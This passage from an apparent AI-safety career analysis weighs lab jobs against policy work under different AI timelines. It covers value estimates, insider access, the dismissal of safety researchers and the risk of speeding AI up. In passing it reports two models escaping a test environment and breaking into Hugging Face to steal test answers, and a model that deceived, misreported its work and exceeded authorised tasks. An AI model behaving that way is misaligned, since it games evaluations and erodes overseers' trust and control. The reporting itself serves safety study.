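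Levin does not rule out getting a master's, and is unsure whether the field's current division of effort is far from what these weights imply. The degree is also useful in many kinds of policy jobs if AI comes late. Research designed specifically for late AI does worse by this method, because other people will have time to do it and it relies on guesses about conditions that may never arise.

### Forethought's three dates

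Levin's weights measure how much a person can affect what happens. Taylor and MacAskill add that it also matters how good the future would be if the person succeeded. Preventing an AI takeover is worth less if, say, a small group of people then seizes control.

Three scenarios put full automation of AI research at the end of 2027, in 2035 and in 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI, progress after automation is rapid, and governments have made little use of AI and reached no binding agreements about it. In the 2035 scenario, the United States probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance of leading, and society has had years to get used to AI. In the 2045 scenario, the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower, which gives institutions more time to respond.

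To estimate how good the future would be without an AI takeover, each author multiplied four probabilities. Each one assumes that the outcomes above it in the table went well:

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
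| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures to reflect on those values or to bargain with others | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| All four, recalculated | 0.210 / 0.275 / 0.157 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.042 |

Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, but the note gives 0.14. With the correct product, her 2035 future is worth about 1.75 times her 2045 future, not 1.93 times. MacAskill's 2045 figure has a trivial error and should be 0.042 instead of 0.043. Neither correction changes Taylor's ranking of the three dates, and 2035 is still the best date for both Taylor and MacAskill.

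The comparison of 2027 with 2035 is unaffected. Success is worth roughly 30 percent more in 2035 on Taylor's figures and a little over 50 percent more on MacAskill's. If someone working to prevent takeover could lower the risk by one percentage point in 2035, they would therefore need to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027 before the earlier scenario offered higher leverage. This assumes the two dates are equally likely. If they think 2027 is twice as likely, a reduction of less than one point there would be enough.

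Taylor and MacAskill think early futures are worth less mainly because a few people might seize power, and late futures mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence. Taylor, for example, puts the chance that China gains a decisive advantage over every rival at 10, 30 and 50 percent for the three dates. But most of the gain from 2027 to 2035 comes from the bottom two rows of the table. The top two rows alone would make 2035 only 4 to 6 percent better than 2027. Taylor describes her numbers in the bottom rows as guesses she can't explain, and MacAskill is particularly unsure of the last row.

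The authors acknowledge that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 come out best. The reason for multiplying risk reduction by the value of the future still holds, but a 30 to 50 percent threshold is too uncertain to decide a close choice.

### Workers, funders and the quality of the future

According to Forethought, experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately might well clear the threshold. If AI arrives in 2027, the field will be short of capable people and have little time to train more. The growth figures support this, since they make an extra year of direct work two to six times as valuable in 2027, well above a threshold of 1.3 to 1.5.

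Unlike researchers, who can't save a year of labour, funders can save money for later. If a funder's investments grow as fast as the field's total resources, its share of those resources stays the same, so acting before others arrive loses most of its advantage. It is also hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. With more time, funders can pay for new organisations, and possibly for large numbers of AI workers that can do research under human control. Taylor and MacAskill therefore suggest that funders working on takeover risk focus on dates closer to 2035.

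They also separate work that prevents a takeover from work that improves the future if there is no takeover. If P is the chance of avoiding a takeover and V is the value of the future in that case, the value at stake is P × V. An alignment researcher who raises P adds the increase in P times V, so they should care how good the future would be without a takeover. Someone who raises V, for example by protecting democratic institutions, adds the increase in V times P, so their work counts for more in scenarios where humanity is likely to keep control.

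Taylor and MacAskill think that P is higher if AI comes late, because there will be more safety research and probably slower progress after automation. But today's models may be unusually safe because they learn from human writing, and a later method might lack that advantage. Taylor and MacAskill can't tell whether V is easier to raise early or late, so they tentatively recommend that people who work on the quality of the future plan for long timelines, such as AI arriving in 2045. For work on takeover, they think leverage is highest on timelines of 2 to 10 years, with direct workers focusing on the early end of that range and funders on the late end.

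This division doesn't match the one between companies and institutions. A treaty to prevent an uncontrolled race is mostly takeover work, and an employee who stops a company's executives from using AI to seize power is improving V. The division also hides differences between projects. Taylor puts the risk of a coup in the United States, if the country dominates AI, at 22 percent in the 2027 scenario, 10 percent in 2035 and 7 percent in 2045. Someone working to prevent such a coup has the most risk to reduce if AI comes early, even though the general advice is to plan for later.

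### If today's leading companies lose their lead

Ord thinks the leading AI companies could well be different by 2035, perhaps because a bubble has burst and ruined those that expanded too fast. Taylor and MacAskill also consider it plausible that other companies or a government project will have overtaken today's leaders. That possibility reduces the value of anything tied to a safety worker's current employer. The trust of its executives and knowledge of its internal procedures might be very useful in 2028 but hardly matter by 2035. Published research and general skill in securing models would still be useful elsewhere.

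The AI safety community now has close ties to the leading AI companies. Taylor and MacAskill think this makes those companies more likely to adopt its methods and listen to its less common concerns, such as whether AI systems could be sentient. They expect the community to have much less access to a government-run project, and less still if China takes the lead. This favors using influence inside companies soon rather than counting on it for a plan that matures in the mid-2030s.

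When a new company takes the lead in AI, laws lose less of their effect than work inside the old leader does, unless the new leader is in another country. American rules could bind a new American leader while doing little about a Chinese one. Delaney accordingly treats US government policy as useful on almost all timelines, internal company policy as useful even on very short ones, and policy in China and in middle powers as more useful on medium and long ones.

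A policy can also help if timelines are short but do harm if they are long. Ord's example is American limits on exports of advanced chips. They were meant to hold China back, but they gave it a reason to build its own chip industry, and by 2035 it will have had 13 years to get good at making chips. He also advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever now runs the companies and governments.

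### If AI can do much of the research

Automated research could weaken the case for both early and late plans. If AI systems will soon do far more safety research than people can, much of today's human research may add little. Some people in the field go further and expect most of the safety work that matters to happen at "crunch time", with AI doing much of it. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* grants that this view has some logic but suggests that it reflects a lack of ideas about what to do now.

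Ord calculated the discount in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to a proposal that researchers postpone questions AI could help to answer. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on a question as humans before anyone needs the answer, and that otherwise it will do almost none. Human work on the question now then keeps about half its value. If the chance is 90 percent, it keeps about a tenth. Ord doesn't think losing half its value should rule a project out, because a person's best project on one kind of question is fairly often more than twice as good as their best on another.

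He also finds it hard to be more than 90 percent confident that the help will come in time. People outside the companies might not have access to the best systems, and AI might improve at engineering well before it improves at philosophical or conceptual work. People may also need an answer earlier than they expect, because others take time to accept a new idea. Cotton-Barratt, who discussed this with him, thought confidence above 90 percent was reasonable for some questions, since a very large increase in research capacity would make many of them easy.

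The discount should be largest for research that an AI system could do alone and that nobody needs until late. It should be much smaller for alignment experiments that will shape the first automated researchers, because those systems can't do the work that has to come before them. AI might cut the time a legislative adviser needs to draft a bill from months to hours, but lawmakers would still have to negotiate and vote on it. If research speeds up and legislatures don't, winning lawmakers' agreement becomes a larger part of the delay, and starting that work early becomes more valuable.

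## What safety staff inside a company can change, and how soon

An employee of an AI company can often avoid that delay. They may need to convince only a few managers before the company acts on a safety finding, and this is the main reason to think short timelines favour jobs at these companies.

Timing alone gives safety work inside a company a moderate advantage over work on laws. A change that a company makes immediately is worth about 1.4 times as much as an equally good law that takes effect in January 2033 on Ord's forecast, 2.7 times as much on Kokotajlo's March figures and at least 4 times as much on his November ones. If effort counts three times as much in scenarios where AI arrives before the law, the ratios rise to about 2.3, 6 and 10.

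The choice depends heavily on how much employees can change, because even the largest ratio wouldn't make up for having very little influence. Suppose an employee has a 1 percent chance of changing a company's decision, and a legislative adviser has a 20 percent chance of getting an equally useful clause into the law. The adviser's work is then worth more under all three forecasts.

### Access to unreleased models

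In *The Game Board has been Flipped*, from early 2025, Lintz expected AI companies to keep more of their best models to themselves. A company might earn more by using a model than by selling access to it, or might prefer to spend its computing power on building the next one. Companies could raise so much from investors that they hardly needed revenue from releases, and a release could reveal that a company's AI had begun to speed up the company's own research. Outside researchers would then have weaker models and know less about the state of the art, so Lintz warned that they might be able to contribute little.

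Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, disputed the advantage of insiders. He pointed out that in early 2025, models anyone could download were closer to the best ones than they had been a year or two earlier. Lintz answered that insiders would matter most around the time AI reached human level, when companies would have locked everything down. Both could be right, since Lintz was predicting a later period.

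Some later events support Lintz. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of them was a research prototype OpenAI never meant to release. Independent researchers had no chance to study the prototype before the attack, and afterward OpenAI restricted its own researchers' access too.

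But companies have also let more outsiders in. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations had. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine its internal records. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to assess its safety work from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see source code, training data and copies of models saved during training, depending on the assessment. Apollo will have six people there for four months, with access to some unreleased models.

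This is less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it without OpenAI's approval. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

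A job at the company doesn't guarantee good access either. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that some employees of AI companies say they have little more access than academics do. An assessor at Apollo may well see more of an unreleased model than a safety researcher on the wrong team at OpenAI. An independent researcher without an agreement like Apollo's is closer to the position Lintz predicted, at least for the newest models. Outsiders also need the company's consent, which it might withdraw if it is in a hurry.

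### From tests to release decisions

In September 2026, OpenAI called off the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems found in internal tests. The model scored worse for deception than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking. It had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). NDTV Profit reports in *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* that OpenAI's researchers flagged the problems, and that the company also paused the training of some capable models while it strengthened its safeguards.

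It is hard to say how much of this was due to safety staff. The faults also made Astra a worse product, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and both Altman and Amodei had called for slower AI development earlier that month. A model that customers loved but safety staff thought dangerous would be a much better test of their influence.

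Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. That statement doesn't cover what OpenAI allows inside the company, where full automation of AI research would happen. A safety employee who expects short timelines should care at least as much about internal use as about releases.

Governments changed release decisions just as quickly that summer. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Nolan says these interventions had few rules and little transparency. Still, they show that officials who already have the powers they need don't have to wait for a new law. On a short timeline, someone who advises such officials might gain influence as quickly as a tester at OpenAI.

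A safety team's authority inside a company can change within a year or two. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in December 2023 to track catastrophic risks and moved the team's head to other work the following July. By April 2025 the next head had stepped down, and OpenAI had put all safety governance under a committee whose leaders rotate every year, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Someone who joined the team in early 2024 for its influence would have had to rebuild that influence several times.

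### The example a company sets

Companies sometimes copy each other's safety measures, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did after Anthropic's first safety policy. The assessors inside OpenAI are a more recent example. After Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, Altman made a similar promise on 12 September. OpenAI signed agreements for a weaker version about two months later, on 16 November.

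In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of assessors. He also noticed that OpenAI tied the agreements to its commitments under an accord with the White House and didn't mention Altman's promise, so government pressure may have helped produce them. Rivals can also cooperate more directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models and published the results, as OpenAI reported that August.

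Slowing down is much harder to copy, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anca Dragan, the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Few people have more influence inside these companies. If Amodei thinks he needs the government's help to slow down safely, a researcher several levels below him can't expect to bring about a safe slowdown by persuading managers.

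### Evidence that only insiders can produce

Employees can also collect evidence that nobody else could. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report assessing the risk of its models automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on results from Anthropic's internal monitoring of how much its research was speeding up, details of a staff survey, and five passages redacted from the public version of the report. In June, Anthropic also argued in published research that its models were writing the large majority of the code it added to its own software. Lawmakers need figures like these to judge how close AI research is to full automation, so collecting them inside companies can make work on laws and norms more effective.

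Insiders can also help outside investigators. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR published a detailed report in late August, the month after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Under the new agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. How much the public learns may therefore depend on someone inside who knows where to find the records.

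### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Korbak in early October, along with two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The three had been unusually influential. Wang coined the term "pacing," which the July statement used. A commentator quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* credits all three with central roles in the Hugging Face investigation and in efforts to get companies to agree on a standard for keeping AI systems monitorable.

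Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni wrote that the company said he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. Wang's dismissal concerned access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three said board members and top executives knew about their outside contacts.

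OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it doesn't dismiss anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it described a breach of trust that went beyond what their letter covered. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that, according to the company, each had violated policies more than once. OpenAI hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

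The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. That now looks too pessimistic, since METR was one of the four organisations that signed agreements in November. They also feared that their former colleagues would be afraid to speak, which is much harder to check. On either account, three people who had built up a lot of influence inside the company lost it within days. Their public work, including the METR report and the July statement, is still available for anyone to read.

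Other employees have left by choice. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at Anthropic, resigned in September and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was real but inadequate given the pressure it was under. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and his post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), but kept his job. Coxon probably drew more attention to the risks by leaving than he could have by staying, but an employee can draw attention this way only once.

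### Ten people at a careless company

All these cases come from companies that already employ many people who worry about AI risk. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, considers a company that talks about safety but doesn't take misalignment seriously, where only ten employees do. They have few resources and little political capital, and the company will let them do something only if that is less trouble than firing them. Shlegeris still thinks that ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from such a company, and he wants every major developer to have at least a few.

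He usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though his advice depends on their skills. He thinks one more person matters much less at Anthropic, where many people will already be trying to put reasonable safety measures in place. Anthropic could still be a good place to do research that other companies can use.

Cotton-Barratt assumes that each doubling of the total amount of work does the same amount of good. If that roughly holds for a company's safety staff, an eleventh person adds almost ten times as much as a hundred-and-first. But this comparison assumes that safety staff are equally effective at both companies. If the careless company ignores nine tenths of what its safety staff propose, the advantage of joining it disappears.

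Signatures on the July statement give some idea of where worried employees work. As of 28 July, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's (Mowshowitz 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). That is still 350 people at OpenAI and 199 at Google DeepMind, although far fewer of them will work on safety. Mowshowitz described xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as conspicuously missing. If its absence means that xAI has few worried employees, the staffing argument favours xAI over the other three.

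Readers of Shlegeris's post disagreed about how much computing power the ten people would get. He imagined 3 percent of the company's total. One commenter said the ten would make up about 1 percent of a research staff of 1,000, but had persuaded Shlegeris to go higher because many of their requests would be obviously reasonable. Another commenter, drawing on experience at Google, also started at 1 percent but went down to perhaps 0.3 percent, because safety teams use less computing power than teams that build the most capable models and a careless company would value safety work less.

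OpenAI's record supports the lower estimates. The company promised 20 percent of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and said it had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. A careless company would be unlikely to give its safety staff more than OpenAI did.

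The commenter who estimated 0.3 percent thought that much computing power was enough for useful safety work, so the disagreement about the amount may not matter much. Their main objection was that safety staff can do almost nothing useful without making someone else's work harder. Even getting information means bothering other teams. Shlegeris conceded that some of the ten would need unusual persistence and political skill. Others doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would achieve much. The researchers might not be able to find out what other teams were doing, or the company might decide that people like them cause trouble and stop hiring them. If AI did most of the work, a small trusted group could also run the most important project without telling them.

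Shlegeris thinks that companies are most likely to have this little will to reduce misalignment risk if timelines are short. This weakens the simple case for taking a lab job on a short timeline, because although the work is more urgent, a company racing to finish has less patience for anyone who slows it down. Joining might still be worthwhile, because the risk is higher and few other people are there to reduce it. Someone who expects this should give less weight to research that the company would have to choose to adopt, and more to whether they could get a measure adopted with very little support.

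### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith worked for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, where he wrote about the risk of AI seeking power. In late 2025 he left to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. He explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

Carlsmith thinks his background suits this work especially well, and that the work will matter more as AI systems gain influence. He also raises the serious objection that most of the danger from misalignment may come from AIs that disobey the document, in which case improving its wording would do little. He gives this some weight, but answers that an AI could cause a catastrophe while following flawed instructions, and that it isn't always clear whether an AI is following them. The document could also affect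 other risks, such as people using AI to seize power.

Carlsmith also argues more generally that companies at the frontier can do some useful things better than others can. They can study the newest models and publish what they learn, demonstrate dangerous behaviour, establish good practices, support regulation, and put large amounts of AI labour into alignment research when the time is right. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, though he is wary of any plan that relies on it doing them even when that would cripple its business. He judges that the good Anthropic does this way outweighs the harm it does by adding to the AI race, but he is less sure than he would like to be.

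Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also thinks the work of slowing AI down shouldn't be left only to outsiders, because a company can help by sharing evidence of danger and supporting the right rules.

One commenter thought Carlsmith could do more good as a lobbyist or diplomat working towards a treaty. Carlsmith says much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he doesn't explain how he made that comparison. His post is a good argument that this job could be valuable for him, but much weaker evidence that lab jobs are better than institutional work. His argument also depends more on his fit for the role than on any particular timeline.

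He treats the job partly as a way to learn how AI companies work, and says he would leave if he concluded that taking it was a mistake. This is sensible for someone who can return to their old career. But if timelines are short, even a year spent finding out may be a large part of the time left.

### Questions about a particular role

A candidate can ask what they would have the authority to decide. Someone who runs the tests that a release depends on can produce a result that managers have to deal with. A researcher whose work the company may ignore can estimate how likely it is to be used, and could ask for an example of something the team changed in the past year. Candidates can also ask which unreleased models they would be able to use. If there are none, a job at METR or Apollo might offer better access.

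The candidate should next find out who can overrule whoever holds the role, and whether anyone can overrule those people. Jain can hold back a model only as long as OpenAI's leaders support the decision. One commenter on Carlsmith's post pointed out that a trust controlled three of the five seats on Anthropic's board in November 2024, so investors couldn't simply replace Amodei with someone keener on profits. But a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust first. The candidate should also ask whether the role would keep its authority under a new manager or after a reorganisation.

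Finally, the candidate could ask what would happen in a rush, including who can waive a test when a launch is late, whether other teams can take the safety team's computing power, and whether the same checks apply to models that stay inside the company. It would also help to know how the company behaved the last time safety work threatened to delay something important. These answers matter most to people with short timelines, because the rush may begin before they have earned anyone's trust.

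## Counting the harm that a lab job may do

A candidate who gets good answers to all these questions could still do harm by taking the job. The company pays its staff to help it succeed, which includes building more powerful AI sooner. The job may also change what an employee believes, what they can say in public and how much money they would lose by leaving. Several of these effects depend on AI timelines.

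### How safety staff speed AI up

Acceleration means bringing powerful AI closer by helping a developer make progress. 80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier companies have this effect. Researchers who train larger models contribute directly, while sales and fundraising staff contribute by bringing in money. Its review rates work on larger models as the most accelerating and work after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, as much less so. That ranking is a poor guide to current jobs, because companies have made large gains from the later stages of training since late 2024.

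Some safety research also speeds up AI development. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second rates highly. RLHF makes models more likely to do what people want. It also helped turn them into products such as ChatGPT, which attracted investment and competitors to the field.

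Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 and defends that decision in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In the comments, one participant guessed that if ChatGPT had raised total investment in AI by 2 to 5 percent, it might have brought human-level AI one or two weeks closer, with some further acceleration from other effects. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that a small early push can bring catastrophe much closer, and that such pushes would quickly add up if every alignment researcher reasoned like Christiano. The second objection is stronger. If progress is exponential, a two-week push brings every later milestone only two weeks closer, but fifty such pushes would bring each one almost two years closer.

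Few safety researchers will produce anything as commercially useful as RLHF. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Ben Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 people work full-time on the risk of losing control of AI, and that 100,000 to a million work on making AI more capable. If everyone in each group contributes equally, and a year's delay is worth one more year of the world's safety work, then each year one of 2,000 safety researchers adds 1/2,000 of a year of safety work, and one of 100,000 capabilities workers takes away 1/100,000 of a year. A safety researcher would therefore have to speed AI up 50 times as much as the average capabilities worker to cancel out their own safety work.

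This is reassuring about ordinary safety jobs, but some researchers may affect progress far more than the average. One contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of expert views, argued that one more researcher hardly matters in a field with about 6,000 authors at a leading conference. If only 6,000 people drive progress, the threshold falls from 50 to 3. Another thought that top researchers single-handedly account for large amounts of progress. The calculation also leaves out the time that delay gives governments to act.

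### What a lost month costs

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from a guess that superintelligence would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it had arrived that year. Each further year of alignment research might lower the risk by about one percentage point. If so, losing a month of that research would raise the risk by about 0.08 points, no matter when the loss occurs.

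Cotton-Barratt assumes that each doubling of the total work does the same amount of good. If so, losing a month does more harm when fewer months remain. If work continues at a steady pace and only future work counts, losing one month out of 24 does about five times as much harm as losing one out of 120. Including work already done would narrow that gap.

But a short timeline also leaves less time in which to speed AI up. Suppose an employee stays until the milestone and makes AI progress 0.1 percent faster throughout. They bring the milestone about 18 hours closer if it was two years away, and nearly four days closer if it was ten. If every month is worth the same, the job does five times as much harm on the ten-year timeline. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption, a month is worth five times as much on the two-year timeline, so the job does the same harm on both. A published technique that puts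 the whole field a month ahead would then do five times as much harm on the two-year timeline.

Some months also matter more than others. *Slowing AI* gives several reasons to think that crunch time, the period just before dangerous models arrive, is worth more than the time before it. Researchers can study models close to the dangerous ones, and governments are more likely to be paying attention. However, more people are working on the problem by then, and the post doesn't estimate how much more the time is worth. Someone who speeds AI up when ten years remain mostly shortens the time with today's models, but the same job shortens crunch time if two years remain. Speeding AI up therefore probably does more harm on short timelines, which are also when lab jobs look most attractive for other reasons.

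### Whether moving faster could be safer

80,000 Hours also gives a reason why slowing down could backfire. The world's supply of chips may keep growing while other progress stalls, and this "hardware overhang" could make AI improve very suddenly once research catches up. Christiano made a similar argument about RLHF in a passage that Conjecture quotes. He thought that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would be faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

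Suppose a technique puts AI six months ahead today but brings transformative AI only two months closer, because a shortage of chips still limits the final stage. The world loses six months with weaker models and gains four with stronger ones. That is worthwhile if a month with stronger models is worth more than one and a half months with weaker ones. But the gain depends on progress slowing down later. If AI research will be fully automated in 2027, there is hardly any time to regain those four months.

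Conjecture replied that nobody can clearly separate removing an overhang from discovering new capabilities. A contributor to *Anonymous advice* added that some safety problems need many years of work even with advanced AI to study. The contributor imagined a problem that would take 20 years to solve without such AI and 10 years with it, and a disaster that would come five years after the AI arrived. Researchers could do half the work in those five years, so they would need ten years before the AI arrived to do the other half. Making the AI arrive sooner would only reduce the time they had for that earlier work.

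AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists another argument for speed, which is that the best plan may be to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do safety work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches a similar conclusion when he considers only the interests of particular people, not the value of creating future generations. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Because a company can't easily pause alone, this plan depends heavily on laws or agreements prepared beforehand.

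A careful company that moves faster might also keep careless ones out of the lead. 80,000 Hours accepts this argument, but only for people who think a particular company is unusually responsible. But faster progress at such a company may also speed up its rivals, who can copy its ideas or race harder. Carlsmith, who thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, notes that a fair comparison with a world without the company has to consider what its staff would be doing instead. *Slowing AI* points out that a leading company can slow down later by giving up some of its lead. An employee who adds a month to a careful company's lead may therefore be giving it an extra month for caution, if it uses the time that way.

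### If someone else would take the job

Many people apply to AI companies, so a candidate might think that someone else would do the same harm anyway. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) discussed this kind of reasoning, which 80,000 Hours promoted in its early years. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations doesn't really save 100 lives if another surgeon would have performed most of them. By the same logic, taking a harmful job does less harm than it seems to, though 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect* acknowledged that it still does some.

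80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) includes an apology for sometimes oversimplifying the argument that someone else would do the job anyway, including when using it as a partial defence of harmful jobs. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, and its first choice will probably do better work than its second. The effects are also hard to trace, since whoever would have taken the job will do something else. Even if half of a very large harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still large. According to the later review of frontier companies, their high pay and fast hiring suggest they are short of talent.

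There is also a moral objection. On most non-consequentialist theories, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (Todd and MacAskill, 2017) concluded that a career that directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem greater than the harm.

The replaceability argument is also weaker on short timelines. If a company needs six months to fill a vacancy, a candidate who turns the job down prevents a quarter of its harm if two years remain, but only a twentieth if ten years remain.

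Anyone who discounts the harm in this way should discount the good too, though perhaps not equally. Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that safety staff at AI companies do more harm than good. One commenter replied that their replacements would be less skilled and care less about safety, so even capabilities jobs were probably worth taking. That might be true for a senior engineer whose warnings colleagues take seriously. A junior engineer may speed up the company's work within weeks but wait years before anyone asks their opinion, in which case the harm would outweigh the good on a short timeline.

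### What 80,000 Hours recommends

In its review, 80,000 Hours advises, as a rule of thumb, against work if one of its primary effects is to speed up progress towards transformative AI, at least until someone has worked out how to build it safely. It allows exceptions when the work probably reduces risk more than it increases it. It guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is useful however responsible the company is, but that the usefulness of a communications job depends on how responsible the company is.

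80,000 Hours based the review on three surveys. For the first, it asked 22 people it considered well informed and got 11 replies, which it published as *Anonymous advice*. One contributor found it unacceptable to publish any advances in AI capabilities. Another thought it wouldn't be hard to outweigh the harm one engineer does, for example by improving the company's safety research. Eleven replies are enough to show that informed people disagree, but too few to show how common each view is.

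The review first appeared in June 2023. In May 2024, 80,000 Hours decided to update it because events over the previous year had made the organization more concerned about these jobs. The new version came out that August and drew on two further surveys. Its descriptions of particular companies are now old, but the general advice seems much the same. In May 2026, Todd still said the choice was complicated.

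Todd thinks much of the disagreement comes from different views of how likely catastrophe is. Those who think alignment research has no real hope of working want an indefinite pause, and lab jobs do little to bring one about. Those who think humanity will probably survive tend to be keener on working inside labs to improve its chances. Todd also advises people to question their motives if they conclude that their most useful job is at a famous, high-paying company.

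### Changes to beliefs, pay, speech and reputation

Carlsmith's post about joining Anthropic responds to most of the personal objections. One is capture, in which an employee gradually adopts the company's view of the risks. A contributor to *Anonymous advice* would not be surprised if someone joined a lab to learn, made friends there and came to think the risks were overblown without hearing any argument that would have convinced them at the start. Carlsmith hopes that having published his main views will help, and he plans to stay in contact with people who see AI differently. But he doesn't rule out moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right.

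Pay can make it hard to leave, especially when the company rewards people for staying through their first few years. On a short timeline, those may be the years when leaving matters most. Shares in the company also give an employee a reason to oppose safety measures that would hurt its business. Carlsmith intends to live so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, and he accepts that some risk of bias remains. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may also worry about hiring someone who still has a financial stake in an AI company.

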